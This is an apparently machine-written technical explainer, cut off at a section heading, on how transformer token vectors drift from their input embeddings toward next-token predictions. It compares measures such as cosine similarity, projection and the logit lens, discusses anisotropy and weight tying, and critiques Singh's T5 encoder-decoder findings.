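# How token vectors move away from their input embeddings in decoder-only and encoder-decoder transformers

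## Tokens, embeddings and the three kinds of transformer

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers) for each token. At first, this vector depends only on the token's identity and, in some models, its position in the text. The model's layers then update the vector in turn, using information from other tokens, and a model that generates text uses the final version to predict the next token.

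A token's vector starts by representing that token and often has to end as a prediction of another. People who interpret models by reading their intermediate vectors need to know how far the vector moves in between. This distance may differ between kinds of transformer, because they differ in which tokens each position can attend to and in what each position is trained to do.

### From text to vectors

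T5, a Google model introduced by Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, treats every language task as turning one text into another. One of the paper's examples is short enough to follow through the whole process. It asks the model to translate "That is good." into German, and the correct output is "Das ist gut." For simplicity, we count each word and the full stop as one token, so the English sentence has four. Real tokenisers often split words into smaller pieces. For example, the tokeniser of BERT, a Google model from 2018, splits "scrolling" into "scroll" and "ing" but keeps "walking" whole, according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020).

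T5's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Each entry has its own row in a matrix, and that row is the token's input embedding. In the baseline T5, a row holds 768 numbers learned during training. The lookup does not depend on context, so "good" gets the same 768 numbers in every sentence. Any difference between two uses of the word has to come from the layers above.

Attention on its own does not account for word order, so transformers encode position separately. Vaswani and colleagues add a position vector to each embedding. BERT does the same and also adds a vector that marks which of two text segments the token belongs to. T5 leaves the embedding unchanged and adjusts the attention between two tokens according to the distance between them. The vector that enters T5's first layer is therefore the input embedding itself, while the one that enters BERT's already combines token, position and segment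 information.

### What one layer does

The vector at the position of "good" after a given layer is a token vector, which much of the literature calls a hidden state. A layer changes this vector in two steps.

The first step is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer multiplies every token vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at "good" with the key at each position that "good" can attend to, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. The output at "good" is the weighted sum of the values. If the weights fall mostly on "That", the output consists mostly of information from "That". A layer runs several attention heads in parallel (eight in the original model) and combines their results into one vector of the same width as the token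 vector.

The second step is a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In the original model, it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets any negative values to zero, and projects the result back to 512.

Neither step replaces the vector. A residual connection adds the output of each step to what was already there. Write hₗ for the token vector after layer l, aₗ for the attention output and fₗ for the feed-forward output, which the layer computes after it has added aₗ. The update is then

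hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

With e for the input embedding, and with h₀ = e, a stack of n layers gives

hₙ = e + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (aₙ + fₙ)

The input embedding of "good" is one of the terms added together to make the final vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that information stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some attention heads and feed-forward neurons do this. The formula guarantees only that the embedding is in the sum at the start, so whether it survives to the final layer has to be measured in each model.

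The formula also leaves out normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size and keeps training stable. In the 2017 design, each step adds its output and then normalises the total, which rescales the embedding along with the rest of the sum. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) compares this "post-norm" design with "pre-norm". A pre-norm model normalises only the copy that goes into attention or the feed-forward network, leaves the running sum untouched, and normalises once more just before the prediction. The embedding is an exact term in the sum only in a pre-norm model. BERT and the original translation model are post-norm, while T5 keeps normalisation off the residual path.

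Recent models have mostly followed T5 on this point. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes post-norm as superseded and pre-norm as prevalent. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that some newer models, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, also normalise each step's output before adding it. This changes the size of the additions, but each layer still only adds to the token's vector.

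Kim and colleagues tracked the variance of token vectors in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training. Under pre-norm, the variance came to grow exponentially from layer to layer, while with the extra normalisation its growth was closer to linear. When layers add ever larger vectors to the sum, the input embedding can become a small part of the total even if no layer removes it.

### From the last vector to a prediction

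To predict a token, the model takes the dot product of the final vector, after any last normalisation, with the output embedding of each vocabulary entry. A softmax function turns the 32,000 scores into probabilities, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. Training therefore pushes the final vector towards a high dot product with the correct token's output embedding and lower ones with the rest.

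Some models use a single matrix for input and output embeddings, which is called weight tying, while others learn two separate matrices. Vaswani and colleagues tied the encoder's input embeddings, the decoder's input embeddings and the output embeddings, as did Raffel and colleagues. T5Gemma 2, a recent family of open encoder-decoder models from Google, does the same (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, *T5Gemma 2*, 2025).

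Singh (2023) argues in *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space* that vectors across all layers of a transformer share one space, since the model adds them to each other and finally compares them with token embeddings. This makes it reasonable to measure the distance between a middle-layer vector and an embedding, but it doesn't establish how meaningful that distance is, especially when the input and output embedding matrices are separate.

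### Encoder, decoder and decoder-only model

Three kinds of transformer use the same layer. They differ mainly in their attention mask, a rule that sets some attention weights to zero.

In an encoder stack, the mask blocks nothing, so "That" and "good" can draw on each other. This is two-way attention. In a left-to-right, or causal, stack, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. "Good" can still draw on "That" and "is", but "That" can draw only on itself, so later tokens cannot change its vector.

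BERT is an encoder stack on its own. GPT-style models, called decoder-only, have a single left-to-right stack. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe their smaller BERT model and OpenAI's first GPT as nearly identical in architecture apart from the mask. To translate, a decoder-only model reads the instruction, the English sentence and the German sentence as one sequence, and it processes all of it left to right, including the English.

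Raffel and colleagues measured how this restriction affects performance. They trained a decoder-only model to restore missing pieces of text and then fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where it scored 74.70. A model of the same size with two-way attention over the input and left-to-right attention over the output scored 81.82.

An encoder-decoder model has two stacks. The encoder reads "That is good." with two-way attention. The decoder writes "Das ist gut." from left to right, and each of its layers contains an additional step, cross-attention, between self-attention and the feed-forward network. In cross-attention the queries come from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder's final output. A decoder position that is about to produce "gut" can in this way fetch information from the encoder's vector for "good". With cₗ for the output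 of cross-attention, the decoder's update is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + cₗ + fₗ

The residual path in the decoder starts from the embedding of a German token. English reaches it only through the added terms cₗ.

Zhang and colleagues started both stacks of T5Gemma 2 from the weights of Gemma 3, a decoder-only model. They instead merged the decoder's two attention steps into one, so a single set of attention weights covers the earlier German tokens and all the encoder's vectors. This brings the decoder's update back to the simpler form with two added terms. In a test on an earlier model, the merger lowered average benchmark performance by about 0.3 points. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares Gemma 3, which passes text through one left-to-right stack, with T5Gemma 2, which sends the prompt through a two-way encoder first.

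### What training asks of each position

A decoder-only model learns by predicting the next token at every position. For example, if the text contains "is good", the model should predict "good" at the position of "is". The decoder of an encoder-decoder model has the same task on the output text.

BERT is trained with a task called masked language modelling. Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the positions at random. They replace the token with a placeholder at 80% of these, replace it with a random token at 10%, and leave it unchanged at the remaining 10%. BERT then uses the final vector at each selected position to predict the original token there. It makes no predictions at the other 85% of positions.

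The encoder in T5 or in a translation model has no target token at any position. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) note in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* that a translation encoder's top-layer vectors carry information for the decoder to use, and that no output label depends on any single one of them. Training adjusts the encoder's weights using the error in the decoder's predictions, which flows back through cross-attention, so the encoder learns only what helps the decoder.

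Like BERT's, T5's initial training hides pieces of the input. Raffel and colleagues give the example "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", in which they replace "for inviting" and "last" with numbered placeholders. The encoder reads the altered sentence, and the decoder writes out the missing words. Unlike BERT, T5 doesn't have to predict the missing words directly from the encoder's vector at each gap.

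| Stack | Attention | Token read at one position | Token the final vector must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-style encoder | Two-way | Placeholder for "good" | "good" |
| Encoder in T5 or a translation model | Two-way | "good" | None |
| Decoder in T5 or a translation model | Left-to-right, plus cross-attention | "ist" | "gut" |
| Decoder-only model | Left-to-right | "is" | "good" |

### The one-place shift

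During training, the decoder receives the whole correct German sentence at once and makes all its predictions in parallel, rather than generating the sentence step by step. This works only if the input lags one place behind the target, so the input begins with a start marker.

| Decoder position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token fed in | start marker | Das | ist | gut | . |
| Token to predict | Das | ist | gut | . | end marker |

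*Beyond Language* (2024) works through the same arrangement with "a teacher and you are a student". Gao and Cheng (2024) explain in *Transformer in Touch* that the shift keeps the model from simply learning to copy its input. Without it, position 3 would receive "gut" and have to predict "gut", and the residual connection would carry the answer straight through. The mask stops each position from attending to those on its right. Otherwise position 2 could look one place to the right and find "ist", the token it has to predict. After training, there is no correct sentence to feed in, so the model takes each token it has just produced as its next input.

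A decoder-only model has the same offset between input and target across its whole text. At every position, the sum e + (a₁ + f₁) + … begins with the embedding of the current token, but the model is trained to predict the next one. What remains of the current token's embedding can still help with that prediction. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers, which can only compare input embeddings with output embeddings, would do best by learning which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". But most predictions need more than the current token, and Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, see a structural tension between the residual path, which preserves the current token, and the training target, which is the next token.

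The encoder in T5 is not trained to predict the next token from each vector. Its vector for "good" starts at the embedding of "good" and does not have to end near the embedding of any other token. If the training target is what moves a vector, the decoder's vectors should move away from their own embeddings and towards those of the next tokens, while the encoder's could stay close to where they began.

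## How to measure a vector's distance from its own token and the next one

Testing this idea requires measuring how close a token vector is to the embeddings of its own token and the next one. For a decoder-only model reading "is good", let h be the vector at the position of "is" after some layer, e_in the embedding of "is", and e_next the embedding of "good". Researchers use several measures to compare h with e_in and e_next, and these can give different results for the same vector.

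### Cosine, distance and projection

Cosine similarity compares directions. With |h| for the length of h,

cos(h, e) = h·e / (|h| |e|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the length of h. Euclidean distance, |h − e|, is the straight-line distance between the two points, so it depends on length as well as direction.

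Both measures treat one token at a time. Lys and colleagues also use a projection, which places h on the line that runs through both embeddings:

p = (h − e_in)·(e_next − e_in) / |e_next − e_in|²

At e_in, p is 0, and at e_next it is 1. Movement at right angles to the line has no effect. If the two embeddings have the same length, the formula simplifies to

p = ½ + (h·e_next − h·e_in) / |e_next − e_in|²

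The projection depends on the difference between two dot products, so it is the same when both are large and equal as when both are zero.

Three dimensions are enough to see how the measures disagree. Let e_in = (1, 0, 0) and e_next = (0, 1, 0).

| Token vector h | Cosine to current | Cosine to next | Distance to current | Distance to next | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 3) | 0.32 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.32 | 0 |
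| (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| (0, 4, 1) | 0 | 0.97 | 4.24 | 3.16 | 2.5 |

The vector (1, 0, 3) is the sum of e_in = (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The layers have added a component in a third direction and removed nothing, but the cosine to the current token has dropped from 1 to 0.32. The cosine can therefore fall while the whole embedding is still in the sum.

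p is 0.5 both for (0, 0, 3), which contains neither "is" nor "good", and for (1, 1, 0), which contains both, so a p of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a vector is halfway from "is" to "good". Only the separate cosines distinguish the two cases. The second case does occur in practice. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) report in *InTraVisTo*, which presents a tool for inspecting models such as Mistral and Llama, that the embeddings of the input and output tokens often coexist through the whole stack.

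The vector (0, 4, 1) points almost exactly at the next token, but its length raises its p to 2.5, as if it had gone far past that token. Scaled to length 1, it has a p of 0.99.

Averaging adds another ambiguity. Lys and colleagues report the mean of p at each layer, and they note that tokens in the same sequence may switch at different depths. A mean of 0.5 could come from a layer where every vector is halfway, or from one where only half the vectors have switched.

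### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A model normally scores only its final vector against the output embeddings. The logit lens does the same with a vector from a middle layer:

probabilities = softmax(normalise(h) · U)

U is the matrix of output embeddings. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, this gives a ranking of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary for every position at every layer.

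The top-k match rate is the share of positions at which a chosen token is among the first k in that ranking. Lys and colleagues set k to 5 and computed one rate for the current token and another for the next, over 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text. A cosine of 0.1 is hard to interpret by itself, whereas a place in the top five means that nearly every other token scored lower. But a token in sixth place counts the same as one in last place, so Lys and colleagues also used the cosines and the projection.

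A top-5 rule also tolerates near matches, which are common. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) looked up the nearest neighbours of words in the input embeddings of six recent models and found mostly other spellings of the same word. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest to "run" were all variants with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark. When the target is "run", a top-1 rule could count a vector as a miss because it is closest to "Run".

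The result also depends on which token counts as the next one. Lys and colleagues use the token that follows in the text, while nostalgebraist uses the model's final prediction. These differ whenever the model is wrong. In one passage that Lys and colleagues decode, "chord" follows "musical", but the last layers of Gemma 2 predict "instrument". Measured against "chord", the vector never reaches the next token, even though it has become a prediction of what comes next.

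Vectors from middle layers may not make sense when scored this way. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same predictions, and the lens would return nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen. Residual connections keep vectors in the same coordinates unless a change helps reduce the training loss, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. It still happens to some extent. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B with the logit lens before layer 21, but did get them with a trained lens, which first applies a learned correction for each layer. A low match rate in the middle of a model may therefore mean only that the information is in other coordinates.

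nostalgebraist also compared whole distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · log(P(token) / Q(token))

This quantity changes when P and Q swap places, so it is not a distance. With the final prediction as P, GPT-2 seemed to discard its input after the first layer. Two readers suggested using the input as P instead. The jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller, and the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, well above the bottom.

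### Vector length and normalisation

In real models, vectors get longer from layer to layer, as Kim and colleagues found for the variance of pre-norm models. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, examined more than 30 language models and found that in most of them length grows roughly exponentially with depth:

|hₗ| ≈ e^(αl) |h₀|

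where α is a constant growth rate. The pattern appears during training and is absent from models with random weights.

Growth of 4.5% per layer would multiply a vector's length by about eight over 48 layers. Even if the vector still pointed in exactly the same direction as its own embedding, the distance between them would be about seven times the embedding's length. The vector would be about as far from every other embedding, so Euclidean distance would barely distinguish the current token from the rest of the vocabulary. Growth also distorts the projection p. When the two embeddings have equal length, multiplying h by eight moves p eight times as far from 0.5.

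The remedy is to bring every vector to the same length before comparing it with anything. Models do this themselves before scoring. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the version that Llama uses, called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / |h|

where d is the number of dimensions. This step leaves the direction of h unchanged, so it affects neither the cosines nor the order of tokens under the logit lens, only the probabilities. But RMSNorm usually comes with a learned scale factor for each dimension, and these factors do change the direction. Sun and colleagues point out that one can fold them into the matrix that follows. For the final scoring step, this means that even a model with tied weights compares its last vector with rescaled copies of its input embeddings. nostalgebraist left the learned factors out, while the tool by Brunello and colleagues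 lets the user choose. Two studies of the same model can differ for this reason alone.

The length of the output embeddings also matters. The lens ranks tokens by dot product, not cosine, so a token with a long embedding can outrank one whose embedding is closer in direction to the vector. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues plotted these lengths for OLMo-1B early in training in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026). The lengths increased with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined.

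### Directions that all vectors share

Suppose the 3 in (1, 0, 3) is the same for every token vector at that layer. It then contains no information about "is" but still lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.32. If the other components average out to about zero, subtracting the layer's average vector removes the (0, 0, 3) and leaves (1, 0, 0), the original embedding.

Vectors that cluster around a common direction are called anisotropic. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words. This average would be 0 if the directions were evenly spread. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. More recent models are at least as anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann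 and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports averages from 0.86 in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 in Qwen3-8B across 21 decoder-only models, measured at the layers where each model's languages overlap most.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also checks the ratio of the average vector's length to the average length of the vectors. A ratio near 1 indicates one dominant direction. If all vectors have the same length, the square of this ratio is the average cosine between random pairs.

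A raw cosine needs a baseline when even unrelated words have similar vectors. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random average, which he computes separately for each layer.

Drift compares a token vector with an embedding, so its baseline should do the same:

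adjusted similarity = cos(h, e_in) − average of cos(h, e_random)

The average runs over the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens. The same correction applies to the next token. A baseline from pairs of token vectors would not work, because vectors that are close to each other may all be far from the embedding matrix. The projection needs less correction, because a shared component has no effect on p if it has the same dot product with both embeddings.

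The spread of the baseline also matters. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares what adjacent layers of a Llama model add to their vectors at mismatched tokens. The cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. The standard deviation would be 1/√4096, or about 0.016, for directions drawn evenly at random in the model's 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.32, which looks weak in the three-dimensional example, would be far beyond chance in a real model when compared with either spread.

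Holmström and colleagues tested only decoder-only models and make no claim about encoders. A comparison between an encoder and a decoder therefore needs a separate baseline for each stack. Otherwise, a difference in anisotropy could be mistaken for a difference in drift.

### A few dominant dimensions

The shared direction often comes from very few dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, hᵢeᵢ / (|h| |e|), so we can compute how much each dimension contributes. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) computed these contributions for pairs of token vectors in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens.

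They then removed the largest contributors and checked how well the new cosines accounted for the old ones. After they removed one dimension from BERT's layer 11, the remaining 767 explained less than 5% of the variance. After they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the rest explained 23%. For the input embeddings of both models, the remaining dimensions still explained more than 99%. This difference matters for measuring drift, which involves comparing input embeddings with later vectors that a few dimensions may dominate.

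These dimensions are not necessarily important to the model, since setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tried several corrections and judged them by how well the resulting similarities between words matched human ratings. Standardising, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, worked best. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary a lot between tokens. Replacing the values with their ranks also improved the match, though often by less.

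All these corrections are for comparing vectors within one layer, and applying them to drift takes more care. If a researcher standardises the token vectors and the embeddings separately, each set by its own statistics, the two sets no longer share the same units, and e_in is no longer simply one of the terms that add up to h.

A few tokens with extreme values can also distort an average. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the second of 32 layers gives a few tokens extreme values in a few dimensions. These values stay until layer 31 cancels them, and the layers in between add amounts that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) puts the extreme values at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and tracks them at the token that marks the start of the text. At such a position, the cosine to the current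 token would drop sharply in layer 2 and could partly recover in layer 31 for reasons unrelated to predicting the next token, so leaving these positions out of the average is safer.

### Two embeddings for every token

An untied model has an input embedding and an output embedding for each token, so "the embedding of the next token" could mean either one. With tied weights, the two are the same.

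Distance to the next token is better measured against that token's output embedding, because training pushes the final vector towards it. Measuring against the input embedding could miss a correct prediction entirely, since the two embeddings can be nearly at right angles. Lopardo and colleagues computed the cosine between each token's input and output embeddings in two untied models, and the average was 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B.

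For an untied model, it is then natural to use the input embedding for the current token and the output embedding for the next. The projection now runs from one matrix to the other, so if all vectors move towards the region of the output embeddings, p rises even when they have not moved towards the right token. Comparing the result with the output embeddings of random tokens shows how much of the rise is specific to the right token.

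Brunello and colleagues find that the input matrix makes early layers of untied models more readable, and the output matrix late ones. By default, their tool blends the two:

W(l) = (1 − l/L) · W_in + (l/L) · W_out

where l is the layer and L the total number of layers. This is convenient for reading a model's vectors, but it is unsuitable for locating the switch from the current token to the next, since the formula itself moves from input to output with depth. A safer option in the same tool is to decode every layer with each matrix separately.

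Lys and colleagues measure an untied model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, but do not state which matrix they used for the next token. Their curves for tied models do not have this ambiguity.

The encoder of an encoder-decoder model has no target token, so the input embedding is the only natural reference for its vectors. Measuring their similarity to the next token is still useful as a control, because any rise would have to come from something other than next-token training.

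### What a tied matrix resembles

Lopardo and colleagues tested whether the input role or the output role shapes a tied matrix more by comparing the tied OLMo-1B of February 2024 with an untied version from July 2024. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so the researchers first fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other, then averaged the cosine similarity between matching tokens. The tied matrix had a similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output embeddings and 0.525 to its input embeddings. When they compared the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B with the untied Pythia-2.8B, the similarity was 0.637 for output embeddings and 0.507 for input embeddings.

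Another test, which needs no map, counts how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours two matrices have in common. The tied embeddings of Qwen3-4B shared 71% of these neighbours with the output embeddings of the untied Qwen3-8B and 37% with its input embeddings. Besides tying, the two OLMo models differ in the version of the dataset they learned from, and the two Qwen models differ in size. In all three comparisons, though, the tied embeddings were more similar to the untied model's output embeddings than to its input embeddings.

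The proposed cause is an imbalance in training, because the loss acts directly on the output embeddings but reaches the input embeddings only through all the layers. During the first 1,000 steps of a tied OLMo-1B run, about 70% of the gradient norm, which measures the strength of the training signal, came from the output side.

Lopardo and colleagues tested this by training an OLMo-1B with tied embeddings from scratch, multiplying the input-side gradients by five. They compared it with an unmodified run after 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens.

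| Tied OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps | Similarity to untied input embeddings | Similarity to untied output embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both numbers moved slightly in the predicted direction, and the gap between them shrank from 0.168 to 0.147. In a shorter test, a tenfold increase lowered the similarity to the output embeddings from 0.197 to 0.190 after 1,000 steps and left the other figure almost unchanged. Because each setting was run only once, this is modest evidence that the imbalance contributes to the resemblance, most of which remained after the intervention. The change did not consistently improve benchmark scores.

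In a tied model, the embedding of "is" is also the vector that scores "is" as a prediction, so the token vector starts with a bias towards repeating its own token. The layers have to counteract this bias unless the text repeats. An untied model doesn't have this built-in bias. Using a trained lens, Lopardo and colleagues found a difference of this kind at the input layer, where the best available prediction was 9.2 bits of KL divergence from the final one in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied version. Two decoder-only models with the same training objective could therefore drift by different amounts because only one of them ties its weights.

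It is therefore necessary to know which models do.

| Model | Input and output embeddings | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (original) | Tied | Raffel and colleagues |
| T5Gemma 2 | Tied | Zhang and colleagues |
| BERT, GPT-2 | Tied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tied | Lys and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 | Tied | Shravan |
| Qwen3, up to 4B | Tied | Lopardo and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 8B and above | Separate | Lopardo and colleagues |
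| Mistral | Separate | Brunello and colleagues |
| Pythia, OLMo 2 | Separate | Lopardo and colleagues |

Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google trained further to follow instructions, is based on T5 1.1, a later revision with separate input and output matrices. The original T5's decoder needs only one embedding per token for both comparisons, but in Flan-T5's decoder, similarity to the next token has to be measured using that token's vector from the output matrix.

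## T5's encoder stays near the input token and its decoder leaves it

T5 is convenient for testing whether the training target causes a token vector to move, because its encoder and decoder share an input embedding matrix. In 2023, Singh followed individual vectors through both stacks and gave an early, direct report that encoder vectors stay near the token they started from, while decoder vectors move to the next token. Singh explained the difference by how strongly each token attends to itself. However, the observation is based on very few vectors, and several steps of the explanation fail.

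### Two vectors from one prompt

Singh used a T5-small model further trained to grade free-form answers. The prompt contains a question, a scoring rubric, six graded answers that each end in a label of "000" or "1", and a seventh answer whose label the model has to write. The default settings in Hugging Face's *T5* documentation, which are close to those of T5-small, specify six layers per stack and 512 numbers per token vector.

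Singh followed the token "000" at position 223 through the encoder, comparing its vector with the token embeddings at each layer. The vector stayed near "000" through the encoder's final output. Singh then followed position 0 in the decoder. T5 uses its padding token as the start marker, so the vector began at that token's embedding. It ended near "1", the label the model predicted.

Singh gives no average over positions and no comparison with randomly chosen tokens, so it is unclear how typical these two vectors are. Neither token is an ordinary word. "000" is one of the two answers in the grading task, and the extra training may have changed how the model processes it. The padding token has no meaning to preserve, and it sits at the start of the sequence, where some decoder-only models produce extreme values. The encoder also has only six layers, so its vectors have fewer chances to drift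 than those in larger models with more layers.

### Similarity maps

Singh also drew similarity maps, grids that show how similar each pair of token vectors in a text is. In a map of the input embeddings, brackets and digits form dark squares because they resemble each other, while section markers such as "A:" form light bands because they resemble little else. This pattern is still visible, though less sharp, in the output of Flan-T5's encoder. It is even fuzzier in the output of Falcon-7B, a decoder-only model. Singh attributes this to more mixing in a stack that has to predict a different token from the one it reads.

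The maps are weaker evidence than the two individual vectors because they compare token vectors with each other, not with their embeddings. Suppose a model rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0). The cosine between the two vectors is 0 before and after, so the map is unchanged even though each vector now has a cosine of 0 with its own starting point.

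Falcon's map could also be blurred because all its output vectors share a strong common direction, which would raise every cosine and make the pattern fade, whatever had happened to the individual tokens. Singh judged the maps by eye, and the two models differ in many ways besides the type of stack. The size of the encoder is also uncertain, because the figure's caption names Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, while the main text names the smaller Flan-T5-large.

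Another experiment in the paper, designed for a different question, gives weak evidence against the idea that encoder outputs stay closer to the input embeddings than the outputs of decoder-only models do. Singh averaged a model's top-layer vectors over each segment of a passage and fed the averages back in as if they were input embeddings. The model then had to choose the right ending for the passage from four options. Decoder-only models generally did better than encoder-decoder models of the same size, although encoder outputs should work better as substitute inputs if they stay closer to the embeddings. Without examples in the prompt, the best results under the standard averaging scheme were 83.9% of the normal score for the decoder-only GPT-Neo-1.3B and about 80% for Flan-T5-large. The evidence is weak because averaging mixes many tokens together and because guessing among four endings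 already achieves a good part of the normal score.

A limited search found no later study that repeats the comparison on a T5-type model. As of December 2026, these figures are therefore still most of the direct evidence on how far T5's vectors move from their embeddings.

### Why a vector would stay or leave, according to Singh

Singh's explanation has five premises:

1. A vector has its highest dot product with itself, so each token tends to attend most to itself.
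2. The residual path then adds the unchanged vector back in, which strengthens the pull towards its own token.
3. The encoder's target is its own input, so its vectors can stay where this pull holds them.
4. The decoder's target is the next token, so its vectors have to get away from their own.
5. They can do this only by taking in enough information from other positions.

In T5's decoder, this information can come from the encoder through cross-attention or from earlier output tokens through self-attention. Either way, Singh concludes that attention to other positions must be much stronger overall in the decoder than in the encoder.

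Part of the proposed mechanism is T5's way of handling position. Within each attention head, T5 adds a learned number b to every attention score:

score(m, n) = qₘ · kₙ + b(m − n)

Here m is the attending position, n is the position it attends to, q is a query and k is a key. According to *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), T5 covers all distances with 32 such numbers per head. Small offsets can each have their own number, larger offsets share one with others of similar size, and all offsets above 128 share the same one. Offset 0, where a token attends to itself, has its own number, so a head can reduce attention to the current position without also reducing attention to its neighbours.

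Singh calls this "negative self-bias". Attention applies a softmax to the scores, so adding b to a score multiplies its weight by eᵇ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. In one encoder head of Flan-T5-XL, the bias for offset 0 is −0.66, which roughly halves the token's attention to itself relative to a position with a bias of 0. In one decoder head, the bias is +2.12, which multiplies this relative attention by about eight. That head also favours positions far to the left, and once enough of them are available, most of the attention goes to them instead of the current token.

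Singh found that about 80% of the position curves in the encoders of T5-small and Flan-T5-XL significantly weaken attention to the current token. In the decoder, about 30% of the self-attention heads amplify distant positions. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Fan and Rudnicky, 2023) independently plots two heads of Flan-T5-XL's encoder. One favours nearby tokens, while the other ignores them and allows access to distant ones. These plots support the observation that T5's heads learn very different biases, but two heads are too few to confirm Singh's percentages.

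The percentages also cover fewer cases than they seem to, because Raffel and colleagues gave each head its own biases but shared them across all layers. T5-small has eight heads, so its encoder adds only eight distinct curves to the count. The shared biases alone cannot explain why a vector would move at one depth and not at another.

Negative self-bias cannot explain Singh's decoder example. At position 0, the causal mask lets the padding token attend only to itself, and a softmax over a single score always gives 1, whatever the bias. If the model used the prompt to choose "1" over "000", that information must have come through cross-attention.

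### Attending to oneself

The claim that a token attends most to itself treats attention as a comparison of vectors with vectors. But attention compares queries with keys, and the model computes these with two different learned matrices. A token's score with itself, before any position bias, is

(W_Q h) · (W_K h)

Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), W_K leaves a vector unchanged, and W_Q swaps its two numbers. The first token then has the query (0, 1) and the key (1, 0), so its score is 0 with itself and 1 with the second token. This head attends more to the other token than to the current one, even without a position bias. The angle between a vector and itself therefore doesn't determine whether real heads favour the current token, which has to be measured in each model.

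A token's attention to itself does not necessarily keep its vector near its embedding either. A head multiplies what it reads by its value and output matrices before adding the result to the token's vector. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some heads delete information. These heads attend mainly to the present token, and their combined value and output matrix has large negative eigenvalues, so in some directions they add a negative multiple of what they read. For example, if a head reads h and adds −0.5h, only half of h remains. Stronger attention to itself would then move a vector away from its embedding faster.

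The residual path supports the argument better because it carries the embedding forward whatever the attention weights are. An encoder vector can therefore stay near its input token even if no head attends to that token.

### What T5's encoder is trained to do

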